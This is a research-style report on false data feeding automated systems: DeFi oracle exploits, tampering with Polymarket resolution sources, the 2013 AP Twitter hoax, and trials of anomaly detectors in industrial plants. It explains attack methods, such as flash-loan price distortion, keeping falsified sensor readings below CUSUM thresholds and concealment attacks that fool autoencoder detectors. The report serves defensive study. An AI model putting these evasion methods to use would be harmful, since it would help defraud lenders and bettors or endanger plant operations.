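The slower attack is much cheaper because, for small distortions, the attacker's loss grows with the square of the distortion. However, the attacker has to make the last trade in 150 blocks in a row, which gives people half an hour to notice. A 10% rise is also too small for the attacker to profit by abandoning the collateral at a collateral factor of 0.75, although it could be enough in a program that allows larger loans against the same collateral.

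These losses depend on other traders correcting the price. The computers that maintain the ledger take turns assembling blocks, and someone whose computer assembles two in a row can distort the price at the end of the first and restore it at the start of the second, before anyone else can trade. The attacker then loses only the fees, but still needs the capital. A false price may also last for many blocks in a market where hardly anyone trades, because nobody is there to correct it.

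Averaging also delays the response to real changes. If the price of ETH halves to 1,000 USDC and stays there, the average is still 1,500 after 75 of the 150 blocks, so with a factor of 0.75 the program lends 1,125 USDC against each ETH. For the first 100 blocks, or 20 minutes, anyone can borrow more than the collateral is worth without manipulating anything. A shorter average would reduce this risk but make manipulation easier.

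A geometric average responds less to upward spikes than an arithmetic average does. One block at sixteen times the normal price raises a 150-block geometric average by only 1.9%. But one block at a sixteenth of the normal price lowers the geometric average by 1.8%, compared with 0.6% for the arithmetic average. The geometric average therefore gives less protection against an attacker who wants a low price, for example to make the program sell other people's collateral cheaply.

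### Adding a circuit breaker

A price circuit breaker suspends a feed when the price moves too far from a reference value. Xiong and colleagues simulated one with a time-weighted average in August 2026. Their pool held 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, and the attacker sold 50 ETH to it. The pool price fell 55.56%, from 2,000 to 888.89 USDC, and an unprotected oracle reported the lower price. The time-weighted average moved by less than 5%. The circuit breaker, set to 10%, suspended the feed.

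The simulation tested one attack of one size, and its result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The constant-product formula gives the 55.56% figure, and any average over 12 or more blocks keeps the effect of one false block below 5%. The paper does not specify the length of the average, so the experiment cannot show how the protection compares with the delay after a real crash.

An attacker could also trigger the circuit breaker deliberately. Selling about 5.4 ETH to the simulated pool lowers its price by 10%, so someone could suspend the feed for little money and stop everyone from borrowing. A real crash of more than 10% would also suspend the feed, at a time when the program needs to sell collateral before it loses more value.

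Using several price feeds can help, but in 2024 an attacker took $19 million from the lender UwU Lend by manipulating the spot prices used to calculate its median price, according to Zhong and colleagues.

### Three feeds that failed in 2026

| Project | Date | Loss | Origin of the false price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makina | 20 January | $4 million to $5 million | the state of exchange pools at one moment |
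| YieldBlox | 22 February | a little over $10 million | a trade in an almost empty market |
| Ostium | 15 July | $23.75 million | validly signed reports of invented prices |

Makina runs programs that invest deposits and issue shares in return. ChainSecurity's *Makina Core*, an audit of the software, describes two main components, one that handles deposits, withdrawals and the share price, and another that makes the investments and accounts for them. Some of the money was in pools on the exchange Curve, and the accounting valued it from the current state of those pools. According to CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis*, the attacker used a flash loan to distort this valuation and profited from the resulting rise in the share price. The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026) puts the loan at 280 million USDC.

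The distortion lasted for a single transaction, so a time-weighted average would have given it no weight. Rekt's *Makina* (2026) reports that Makina had commissioned six audits, but the scope document for one of them excluded certain losses from manipulated oracle prices and pools.

The attacker may not have received most of the money. Some traders run bots that watch for profitable transactions and get their own version into the ledger first. According to AMBCrypto, Makina said such a bot ultimately carried out the exploit and a monitoring service had flagged suspicious activity one block earlier. On Ethereum, that is about 12 seconds, enough time for an automatic pause but not for a person to respond. CertiK valued the 1,299 ETH taken at about $4.13 million, while estimates of the pool's loss are closer to $5 million.

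At YieldBlox, the oracle did use an average. YieldBlox operated a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain using Blend, software that lets each operator choose which assets to accept as collateral and which oracle to use. The pool accepted a token called USTRY, worth about $1.06. Its oracle, Reflector, calculated a volume-weighted average of recent trades on Stellar's own exchange:

average price = Σ(pᵢ · vᵢ) / Σvᵢ

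Here pᵢ is the price of trade i and vᵢ is its volume. If traders have exchanged 10,000 USTRY at $1.06, a trade of 1 USTRY at $107 raises the average by about one cent. If the $107 trade is the only one in the period, the average is $107, however small the trade.

The USTRY market had almost no trading. Reflector said that the only market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell, had withdrawn and that hourly volume was below one dollar, as reported in Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar*. Script3, the developer of YieldBlox, said there had been no other trades within 15 minutes, according to Inabinet, an analyst at the newsletter Bankless. The attacker moved the price to about $107, according to BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026).

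According to the security firm QuillAudits, the attacker deposited 13,003 USTRY and borrowed 1,000,196.70 USDC, then deposited another 140,000 USTRY and borrowed about 61.2 million XLM, Stellar's currency. The lending program valued the collateral at $107 per USTRY, or $16.4 million in total. At $1.06 per USTRY, it was worth about $162,000. The operators of Stellar's main computers later froze addresses that held 48 million XLM, worth about $7.5 million.

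Script3 blamed oracle manipulation, but Reflector said its oracle had "quoted correct prices" and blamed the illiquid market. Reflector's claim is defensible, since the trade took place and the average was calculated correctly. The mistake was using that average to value 153,000 tokens when nobody would have bought them at that price. BlockSec attributes the loss to YieldBlox's configuration of the pool, not to a fault in Blend. Either a minimum trading volume or a limit on how far the price could jump between updates would have prevented this attack. A time-weighted average might have helped less, because nobody was in the market to correct the false price.

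The false prices in the Ostium exploit came from outside any market. Ostium runs an exchange where people bet on asset prices, and a vault funded by outside depositors pays the winners. The exchange accepts price reports with a valid digital signature. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) reports that, according to Ostium's post-mortem, an attacker gained unauthorised access to its systems outside the blockchain and submitted fraudulent Bitcoin prices.

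The attacker first tried a position of 100 USDC, which produced an artificial profit of about 898 USDC. The main batch of trades then paid out 11.9 million USDC, and six more rounds brought the total to 23.75 million. Automated monitoring eventually stopped further withdrawals. Traders' collateral was in a separate contract and stayed safe, according to QuillAudits. The exchange reopened on 23 July.

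Security firms have described the breach as the theft of a signing key. Ostium has referred more generally to compromised systems, and an intruder who could make those systems sign false prices would not have needed to take the key. Either way, the signatures were valid and passed the check. A deeper market or a longer average of market prices would have made no difference, because the attacker could sign any price. The exchange needed a check that did not depend on the signing system, such as a comparison with a separate price feed.

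A simple limit on price changes would also have blocked the attacker's trades. DeFiprime's *The Ostium Exploit* found in the ledger that he bought Bitcoin at $5,000 and sold it near $60,000. An attacker who knew of a 10% limit could still have profited from smaller changes, but he would have needed larger positions or more trades, and the monitoring would have had more time to respond.

### Mango Markets and the dispute over fraud

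The best-known attack of this kind took place in October 2022, when Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to raise the price of MNGO, the token of the trading and lending platform Mango Markets. He then used his inflated position as collateral to borrow about $110 million in other assets. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". In April 2024, a jury in New York found him guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

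Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025, as TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports. He overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. To justify the district, they had argued that a company working for one of the exchanges involved had staff in Manhattan, and that an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO because of the false price. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), the judge found that neither fact was an essential part of the alleged crimes.

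The wire fraud ruling depended on whether Eisenberg had made a false statement. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button he had implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge reasoned that the platform had measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had not made a false statement about it. He also found no evidence that borrowing on Mango Markets included a promise to repay, since the platform had no terms of service.

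Prosecutors appealed. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argued in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compared the platform's algorithm to the software banks use to approve loans. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

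Some supporters of Eisenberg believe that "code is law", meaning that people may do anything a program's rules allow. The ruling only partly supports this view. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by Mango's rules. A wire fraud case might also end differently if the platform's written terms required borrowers to repay.

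The central disagreement is about who is responsible for the meaning of a price. Someone who tells a bank that his house is worth ten times its value is lying. Eisenberg made no such statement to Mango Markets, but his trades moved the price, and the platform wrongly treated it as accurate. His defenders see a design flaw that the platform had chosen to accept. Prosecutors see a false signal that he created to obtain money, and they treat the software like any other victim. The prosecutors' view seems closer to how markets outside the blockchain treat manipulative trades, but the appeals court has to decide whether it fits the wire fraud law.

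### Why the totals differ

Zhong and colleagues collected 95 price manipulation attacks with total losses of $381 million. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Price is Only the Symptom*, counted 276 attacks between October 2020 and March 2026, with losses of $524 million. The average loss is about $4.0 million in the first collection and $1.9 million in the second, evidently because a broader search adds many small cases.

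Researchers also disagree about what to count. Wu and colleagues include every attack that corrupts a value a program uses for financial decisions, even when nobody manipulated a price directly. One example is the token XDK, which an attacker exploited in February 2026. Whenever someone sold XDK to a pool, the token's program removed some XDK from the pool without removing a matching amount of the other asset. The attacker repeated the process until XDK was scarce in the pool and therefore expensive. In the pool of 1,000 ETH, a similar fault that removed 500 ETH would double the price of ETH without anyone paying 828,427 USDC.

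*Following Devils' Footprint* (2025) uses a narrower definition. It excludes seven events that appear in two other datasets, because a flaw in the victim's program logic was the cause, because an ordinary account rather than a program started the attack, or because nobody had publicly reported the incident. Its criteria would probably exclude XDK too.

Lists of attacks can also omit large ones. A list by Wu and colleagues of the ten largest attacks of 2025 and early 2026 includes Makina, which lost $5.1 million, but not YieldBlox, whose loss of about $10 million would have ranked second. All ten attacks took place on Ethereum or blockchains that run the same kind of program. YieldBlox ran on Stellar, which does not. The study covers attacks up to March 2026, so it also leaves out Ostium.

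None of these totals includes every attack. Zhong and colleagues ran their detection software on 968 suspicious transactions from a company they worked with and confirmed 147 price manipulation attacks. Of these, 81 had not previously been identified as price manipulation, even though the transactions were on public ledgers.

### What a public ledger records

For a known attack, the ledger is more exact than the evidence in any of the earlier sections. It records the order of the trades, their amounts and the prices the program accepted. Anyone can calculate the attacker's profit at Ostium without relying on Ostium's account, because the trade records include the false Bitcoin prices. Published losses usually differ because they use different exchange rates, or because some count what the victim lost and others count what the attacker kept.

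The ledger shows much less about events outside it. DeFiprime pointed out that it could not show how Ostium's attacker was able to submit his prices, so outsiders had to wait for the company's investigation. The ledger also identifies addresses rather than people. In Makina's case, the address that carried out the attack belonged to a bot that may have copied someone else's idea.

Failed attacks are harder to find than successful ones. A failed transaction may leave an entry on the ledger, but an attacker can first test a plan on a private copy of the blockchain and, if it doesn't work, abandon it without leaving any public trace. Zhong and colleagues used such a copy to simulate a thousand trades for training their software.

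Some weaknesses become known because somebody reports them. Wu and colleagues found 91 relevant weaknesses among 1,283 findings from public audits. In April 2026, a team auditing another project reported an oracle flaw to Money On Chain, a group of financial programs that use Bitcoin as collateral. According to its *Panic Button Activation Incident Report*, an attacker could have registered as an oracle and immediately published any Bitcoin price. The operators paused the system before anyone used the flaw, so the case does not appear in any count of losses.

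Deterred attacks leave even less evidence. An attacker who calculates that manipulating a 150-block average would cost more than he could steal never sends the transaction. Loss records therefore contain the programs whose protection was missing or inadequate, and they cannot show the share of attacks that averages and circuit breakers prevent. To estimate that share, researchers would need to compare similar programs with and without each protection, including programs that never lost anything.

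## Investigated incidents: a weather sensor, a war map and a news post

A public ledger rarely shows who was behind a false price or why. Police, journalists and publishers have tried to find out in three other cases. In April 2026, an airport thermometer in Paris showed sudden rises in temperature on two evenings. In November 2025, an online war map showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and in April 2013, a false news post caused a brief fall in the American stock market. The first two cases involve Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as elections and the weather.

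### What a temperature bet pays for

Polymarket users buy shares in an answer to a question, such as whether 21 °C will be the highest temperature in Paris today. A share pays one dollar if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, so a price of 30 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 30%. The contract names a resolution source, the publication or sensor that determines the outcome. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the source for Paris was an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service.

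A bet on a high of at least 21 °C pays if the source's highest reading is 21 °C or more, regardless of the true temperature. If the source's highest reading is 22 °C and the true high is 18 °C, the contract still pays, because the reading is the ground truth used to settle it.

People disagree about whether such a payment is an error. The argument for paying is that both sides knew the source when they bet, and "the highest temperature in Paris" has no exact meaning without one, since a thermometer in a park and one beside a runway will give different readings. Anyone who distrusted the airport station could have allowed for that in the price. If the platform could set aside readings it thought wrong, every loser would have a reason to complain about the thermometer. Bookmakers likewise pay on the official football score even if the referee missed an offside.

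A bookmaker may refuse to pay out on a fixed match, and an insurer that covers accidental fires won't pay an owner who burned down his own house. An honest mistake in the source could favour either side of a bet, but a bettor who tampers with it chooses the error that pays him. If a platform pays him anyway, people have a reason to tamper again.

Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, points out that Polymarket let the Paris payouts stand although it had suspended resolving other bets until the rules and circumstances were clearer, so it evidently had some discretion. But cancelling the payouts could have taken money from winners who knew nothing of any tampering, and blockchain payouts are difficult to recover. A contract could avoid much of this dilemma by paying a few days later and accepting any correction the publisher makes in the meantime. In Paris, people complained about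 the first reading the same evening.

The argument resembles the one over Eisenberg's loan from Mango Markets. An important difference is that Eisenberg traded on markets open to him, while anyone who heated the thermometer interfered with somebody else's equipment.

### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

On 6 April 2026 the temperature at the station stayed around 18 °C all afternoon. In the early evening it rose by about 4 °C in twelve minutes and dropped back about five minutes later. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) puts the start of the rise at about 18:30. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, put it at about 19:00. Most reports give a peak of 22 °C, but Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) gives 22.5 °C.

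According to The Straits Times, the temperature on 15 April reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall as usual. It then jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. On both days the spike set the day's highest temperature.

No neighbouring station recorded either spike, though a warm air mass large enough to raise the temperature by 5 °C would normally reach other stations too. On 6 April, those stations also recorded no change in wind or humidity that might explain the rise. In DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who used to work for Météo-France, said he had seen nothing like it in 15 years.

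Hallali also noticed that the humidity at the airport station fell sharply during the second spike, as it would with local heating. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%, because warmer air can hold more water. An intruder who altered only the temperature figure in a computer would not have changed the humidity. The drop therefore makes real heat near the sensor more likely than a hacked data feed, although it does not show where the heat came from.

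### The bets and the payouts

Journalists identified these winning bets:

| Date | Account | Bet | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Hoaqin | temperature reaches 21 °C | $735 | won nearly $14,000 |
| 6 April | Hoaqin | highest is not 18 °C | not reported | won $2,200 |
| 15 April | xX25Xx | highest is not 18 °C | $119 | $21,398 profit |
| 15 April | Jiuzhou | highest is 22 °C | $500 | became more than $3,000 |

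Press reports usually put the total winnings at $34,000 ($14,000 for the first day and $20,000 for the second), but the figures in the table add up to about $40,000. Mealha gives almost €30,000 for 6 April alone, which is probably the total for both days. He dates the second spike to 19 April, but that is the day Polymarket changed stations. Kennedy and colleagues say the first bet was on 22 °C, not 21 °C. A contract that covered 21 °C or more would fit both accounts.

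The bet by xX25Xx shows why the evening is a good time to corrupt a daily maximum. xX25Xx made a profit of $21,398 on a stake of $119, which means buying about 21,500 shares at an average of 0.55 cents each. The temperature was already falling, so traders were almost certain that the day's high would be 18 °C. (They evidently counted 18.8 °C as 18.) Ignoring fees, traders on the other side had risked $21,398 to win $119. A few hours earlier, the outcome would have been less certain and the same bet would have cost more.

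The amount others were willing to stake limited the gain. The two daily contracts together attracted about $1.4 million, and each had more than twice the usual volume for Paris temperatures in April. But warming a thermometer costs no more when more money is bet on it, unlike raising a price on an exchange, which costs more when the pool is larger.

### Who noticed, and what they suspected

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed the first reading on the evening of 6 April and alerted Météo-France after each spike, according to Kennedy and colleagues. Sébastien Brana, one of the association's administrators, said in a report carried by Newswav that they at first suspected a drifting sensor or a maintenance problem. Polymarket traders also questioned the readings on a French weather forum. Hallali was watching the station because his company certifies data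 for parametric insurance, which pays automatically when a measurement crosses an agreed value. A false temperature could therefore trigger an insurance payment as well as a payout on a bet.

Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency told DL News that it had acted on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. It has not said publicly what the physical findings were. The maximum penalty for the offence is seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000, according to Ta Nea.

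The hairdryer that appears in many headlines is a rumour. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) traces it to online forums, where people suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. Others proposed a laser or boiling water. Two meteorologists, Hallali and Paul Marquis, consider a portable heat source plausible, but nobody has publicly produced a device, a witness or a recording.

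There is probably no recording, because no camera was pointed at the station. *Le Monde* reporters who visited on 23 April found it beside a public road, behind a fence about a metre high. Someone had since put a small pink padlock on the door of the sensor's shelter. According to Clubic, a Polymarket moderator had earlier assured bettors that airport stations were better guarded than others.

The betting records strengthen the suspicion of fraud. Hoaqin's account was less than a month old. xX25Xx's bet came shortly before the second spike and was about twenty times that trader's usual stake, according to the French firm Bubblemaps. The trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

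A winning bet alone proves nothing, because every contract has two sides and any strange reading will make somebody money. The bettor's usual stake of about $6 would also fit someone who regularly buys cheap long shots. The size and timing of the bet are harder to explain as luck, but even a bettor who knew about the tampering in advance may not have carried it out. No public evidence shows that the same person won on both days.

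### The inquiry and the French block

The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an inquiry on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The statement adds that the sensors "may have been hacked" and that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users. This presumably makes the investigators' work harder. Prosecutors do not appear to have announced any arrest or charge.

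Polymarket had reacted faster. From 19 April it settled Paris bets with data from a different airport, Le Bourget, without a public announcement. Aakash Gupta, an analyst of prediction markets, objected that this only replaced one exposed sensor with another. The change may deter someone who is already familiar with the fence at Charles de Gaulle, but the bets still depend on a single station.

On 16 July the regulator ordered French internet providers to block the site on the legal ground that its homepage advertised illegal gambling by displaying live odds. It also cited the sensor case as an example of bets that appeared to be rigged. Polymarket announced on 21 August that it was challenging the block in court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026). Even if the court upholds the block, it will not protect French thermometers,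 because people in other countries can still bet on the temperature in Paris.

American law requires a regulated exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The Paris bettors used Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated.

### A false advance on Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a policy research organisation in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the war in Ukraine. Its analysts infer who controls each area from incoming information, so the front line on the map is a model output. Polymarket used this map to settle bets on the war, including one on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025.

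On 15 November someone edited the map to show Russian forces taking Myrnohrad, although nothing had changed in the city, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. The Polymarket contract paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

Two days later ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised for it. Its statement does not mention Polymarket or Myrnohrad. ISW dates the edit to the night of 15 to 16 November, Eastern time, and says it was removed before the normal working day began on the 16th. According to 404 Media, the map already showed the city under Russian control just before 10:48 UTC (05:48 Eastern) on 15 November, many hours before the night ISW gives.

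The two accounts agree if the time 404 Media reported was actually on 16 November, but this is a guess. The difference matters because the contract had a mid-month deadline, and the edit could help people who bet on a Russian capture only if it came in time.

ISW has not said who made the edit or why. "Unauthorized" could describe an employee who skipped the review or an intruder who broke into an account. 404 Media concluded that someone apparently invented the advance to manipulate the betting. The timing supports that view. The advance's later disappearance adds little support, because ISW's staff would have removed a false edit whatever its purpose.

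ISW also explained that the map does not show changes on the battlefield in real time. Analysts adjust it during the day, and any adjustment is subject to review. The map now carries one note while they are working on it and another when the changes are final. ISW calls only the final version its "canonical assessment" for the day.

Polymarket had therefore paid on a version of the map that ISW did not regard as its finding. A contract that waited for ISW's final note would have avoided this payment, because ISW removed the edit before the next day's work began. Waiting for the note would offer less protection against someone who could change both it and the map.

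### A news post and three minutes of selling

At 13:07 New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to falsely report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 145 points, or 1%, within roughly three minutes. Reuters estimated that the companies in the broader S&P 500 index temporarily lost $136.5 billion in market value. Less than ten minutes after the post, AP staff had announced that the account had been hacked, the White House had confirmed that the president was unharmed, and prices had recovered.

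The $136.5 billion was a change in the shares' paper value, and most owners did nothing. Only those who sold near the bottom lost money, including anyone with a standing order to sell if the price fell below a certain level.

Many commentators blamed programs that scan news and social media for words such as "explosion" and trade within a fraction of a second. Such programs existed and would have treated an AP post as fact, but human traders could also have read a dozen words and sold within seconds. Other programs ignore news and sell because prices are falling, so they could have deepened the fall whether people or programs started it. Market makers may also have withdrawn their offers to buy, which would have made prices move further on a small amount of selling.

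Exchange records contain the time and size of each order, but not whether a headline or a price prompted it. To find out, an investigator would need to know what data each program used. After the much larger crash of 6 May 2010, the two main American market regulators published a joint report that analysed the selling by type of trader. They do not appear to have published anything comparable about the AP post, so the share of the fall that news-reading programs caused remains unknown.

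The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported President Assad, claimed responsibility for the post. In 2016 American prosecutors announced charges against alleged members over a campaign that included it. The charges concerned the hacking and the hoax, and there is no public evidence that the group traded on the market's fall. An attacker can move a market without intending to profit, so investigators who look only for profitable trades may miss him.

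### Publishers who never agreed to be referees

In each case, people or programs with money at stake relied on a single source for a fact. The Paris bets depended on one sensor and the Myrnohrad bet on one map. In 2013, a post from one news agency's account set off a wave of selling, although no other agency had reported an explosion. Checking several independent sources would have helped in all three cases.

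The publishers had not agreed to this use of their work. Météo-France runs the station for aviation, and its readings help crews and controllers plan take-offs and choose runways. Hallali warned that an error in them can be dangerous. A one-metre fence was probably adequate until betting gave people a much stronger reason to warm the thermometer. Polymarket ran the market, but Météo-France had to deal with the consequences. Journalists are exposed too. One in Israel has said that Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes, according to The Straits Times.

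Bets created the same incentive long before the internet, as the historian Jamie Pietruska shows in *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In 1871 the *New York Times* reported that speculators who bet on rainfall sometimes blocked the pipes. By the 1920s, gambling syndicates in American cities settled bets using the official temperatures printed in newspapers. Gamblers offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record. In St. Louis, others altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers.

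The Weather Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures on it. This was a sensible check on the messengers, but it could not detect a false figure that a bribed official had written neatly. People in New Orleans also discussed having newspapers stop printing the weather for a month. The head of the bureau replied that it could not very well keep such important information from the public because of gambling. Publishers today have the same difficulty, because pilots need to be able to read a station's data.

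### What remains unnoticed

The Paris spikes were easy to notice because they were large, came in the evening, when the air normally cools, and appeared at only one station, which enthusiasts and an insurance specialist happened to watch. Someone who wanted to avoid attention could add half a degree in the middle of a sunny afternoon. If a contract uses whole degrees and true maximums are spread evenly between them, that half degree changes the result on half of all days. Comparing the station with its neighbours would often not reveal the change, because their readings normally differ by that much.

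Each such attack would earn less. If 21 °C is already plausible, its shares might cost 30 cents, and a winning stake of $119 would earn about $278 instead of $21,398. But the attacker could repeat the attack many times, and nobody would have an obvious reason to inspect the thermometer.

Bets also give people who lose money a reason to check the source closely for manipulation. Traders were among the first to question the Paris readings. Crude attacks on popular contracts are therefore more likely to be discovered than subtle ones, or than attacks on data that an insurer or a machine uses without public scrutiny.

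Case reports therefore cannot provide a rate of manipulation, because they leave out cases that nobody noticed and may include a few instrument faults that happened to make money for a bettor. A better estimate would require the full records of many stations, from before and after people began to bet on their readings. If isolated spikes became more common at a station after betting began, especially on days with heavy betting, that would be evidence of tampering even without a suspect. Polymarket's move from Charles de Gaulle to Le Bourget allows a small test of this kind, but two known spikes are too few to support a conclusion, and half-degree changes would probably not stand out.

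## Trials of anomaly detection and cross-checking

In Paris, weather enthusiasts noticed the implausible temperatures because they happened to be watching the station. Anomaly detection automates the search for such readings. Researchers have tested it on industrial plants, where many sensors measure one well-understood process, and on networks of weather stations, where each station's readings can be compared with those of its neighbours.

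### Adding up small errors

Suppose a model predicts the next reading of a water tank's level from the last reading and the known flow through the inlet and outlet. The simplest detector raises an alarm when any one reading differs from its prediction by more than a limit, say 5 mm. An attacker who knows the limit can understate the rise by 5 mm at every reading. Each prediction starts from the last false reading, so the errors add up, and after 60 readings the tank is 300 mm fuller than reported.

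A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector also remembers earlier residuals. It keeps a score S and updates it after each reading:

S_new = max(0, S_old + |r| − δ)

Here r is the residual and δ is an allowance for ordinary prediction errors. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose δ is 1 mm and τ is 10 mm. A single error of 5 mm raises S by only 4 mm, and S falls again if the next residuals are small. Errors of 3 mm at every reading raise S by 2 mm each time, so the sixth error sets off the alarm.

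If the alarm has not gone off after n readings, the residuals add up to at most τ + nδ. After 60 readings, the attacker can have hidden at most 70 mm instead of 300. This limit grows with each reading. Setting δ to zero would stop the growth, but ordinary errors would then push the score up until it caused a false alarm. A more accurate model allows a smaller δ, which reduces how much the attacker can hide.

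### Measuring an attacker who is never detected

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays below the threshold. Every detector has a detection rate of zero against such an attacker, so they instead measured how much damage the attacker can do per unit of time, compared with the average time between false alarms.

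One trial used SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The attacker tried to make a tank overflow. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to keep the reported level below 0.8 metres while the real level rose to 1.1. A detector that checked each residual separately could prevent this only with a threshold so low that false alarms were frequent. A CUSUM detector prevented the spill with a threshold that caused a false alarm about every 170 minutes, or more than eight a day. That rate is a rough estimate, because the test without attacks lasted only eight hours and so contained about three false alarms.

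The second trial was less encouraging. The attacker reported a falsely high pH so that the plant would keep adding acid. Water with a pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. The most detailed of the three models delayed the attacker for more than five minutes and the other two for less than three, but none could stop him indefinitely. The thresholds compared in this trial also allowed a false alarm about every two minutes, too often for any control room to tolerate.

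Urbina and his co-authors could not attack a working utility, but they recorded network traffic from a large American one with more than 100 controllers and used it to measure false alarms. CUSUM again limited what an attacker could do undetected more than the single-residual test did. A model that also used a second, closely correlated signal limited the attacker further, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

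In simulations of a power grid's frequency, the choice of controller also mattered. When an attacker tampered with the machinery, a controller that reacts to accumulated error as well as present error brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, and the attacker had to interfere less to stay hidden. This controller did not protect against false sensor readings in the same way, because a controller acting on a false reading corrects the wrong error.

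### Attacks on learned detectors

Building a physical model of a whole plant is a lot of work, so many newer detectors learn from recordings of normal operation. The standard SWaT recording has seven normal days followed by four days with attacks, and covers 51 sensors and actuators. (Sources count the attacks differently: Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, give 36 and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives 41.)

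Erba and Tippenhauer tested whether such detectors had learned the physics or only what typical numbers look like. They replaced readings from periods of attack with simple fakes, such as the sensor's normal average repeated throughout. PASAD, a detector that monitors one sensor at a time, flagged 63% of the original attack readings from a SWaT tank, but only 6% when the constant average replaced them. PASAD measures how far recent readings are from the centre of the normal ones, and the average is close to that centre, so it rarely flagged an unchanging level that a person would find strange in a working tank.

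They also rebuilt a CUSUM detector from the 2016 study and tested it on BATADAL, a simulated water network. Its detection rate fell from 28% to zero. This version predicted a sensor's next value from that sensor's past values, so after a run of identical readings it predicted the same reading again and the residual was tiny. Urbina and colleagues had already found that models work better when they include the controller's commands. If the commands show that a pump is filling the tank, such a model can treat a constant level as an anomaly.

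One detector, which examined three sensors together at two moments 100 time steps apart, still flagged all the attack readings when Erba and Tippenhauer substituted constant values or random noise. When they removed either the comparison between sensors or the comparison over time, it missed constant values. This is good evidence that a detector needs both comparisons, although the data were simulated and covered only three sensors.

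These tests used crude fake readings. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) designed better ones to evade detectors that use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. The detector raises an alarm when the autoencoder reproduces readings badly, as it does with abnormal ones. On data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed, a white-box attacker who altered the readings of four of the 82 sensors cut the share of attack readings flagged from 68% to 12%.

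Another attacker knew only that the plant used a detector of this general type. He trained his own autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and used it to make abnormal readings look normal. With control of every sensor, he reduced detection to 31% on WADI and from 60% to 14% on BATADAL. When he trained on only 5% of the normal WADI recording, or about 16 hours, he reduced detection on WADI to 24%. Having less data is unlikely to have helped him, so differences of this size may be due to chance in training.

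The researchers then ran the detector live on WADI. It caught four of five unconcealed manipulations and none that either kind of attacker tried to hide. Five manipulations is a small sample, but the trial showed that an attacker can calculate convincing readings quickly enough to use them on running equipment.

### Eleven detectors on a real plant

Test results also depend heavily on the plant and the scoring. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the ranking of detectors changed with the metric and the test procedure. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, therefore applied the same falsifications to a simulated chemical process and to recordings from a test facility that circulates liquid sodium. All 11 detectors were limited to false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings, or about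 three a day with a reading every 30 seconds.

For some of the nine falsifications, the table shows the share of falsified readings that the best detector in each family flagged. The "classical" detectors use older statistical methods.

| Falsification | Classical, real plant | Neural, real plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors moved together | 100% | 12% | not possible | not possible |
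| Small changes that look like an operator's | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
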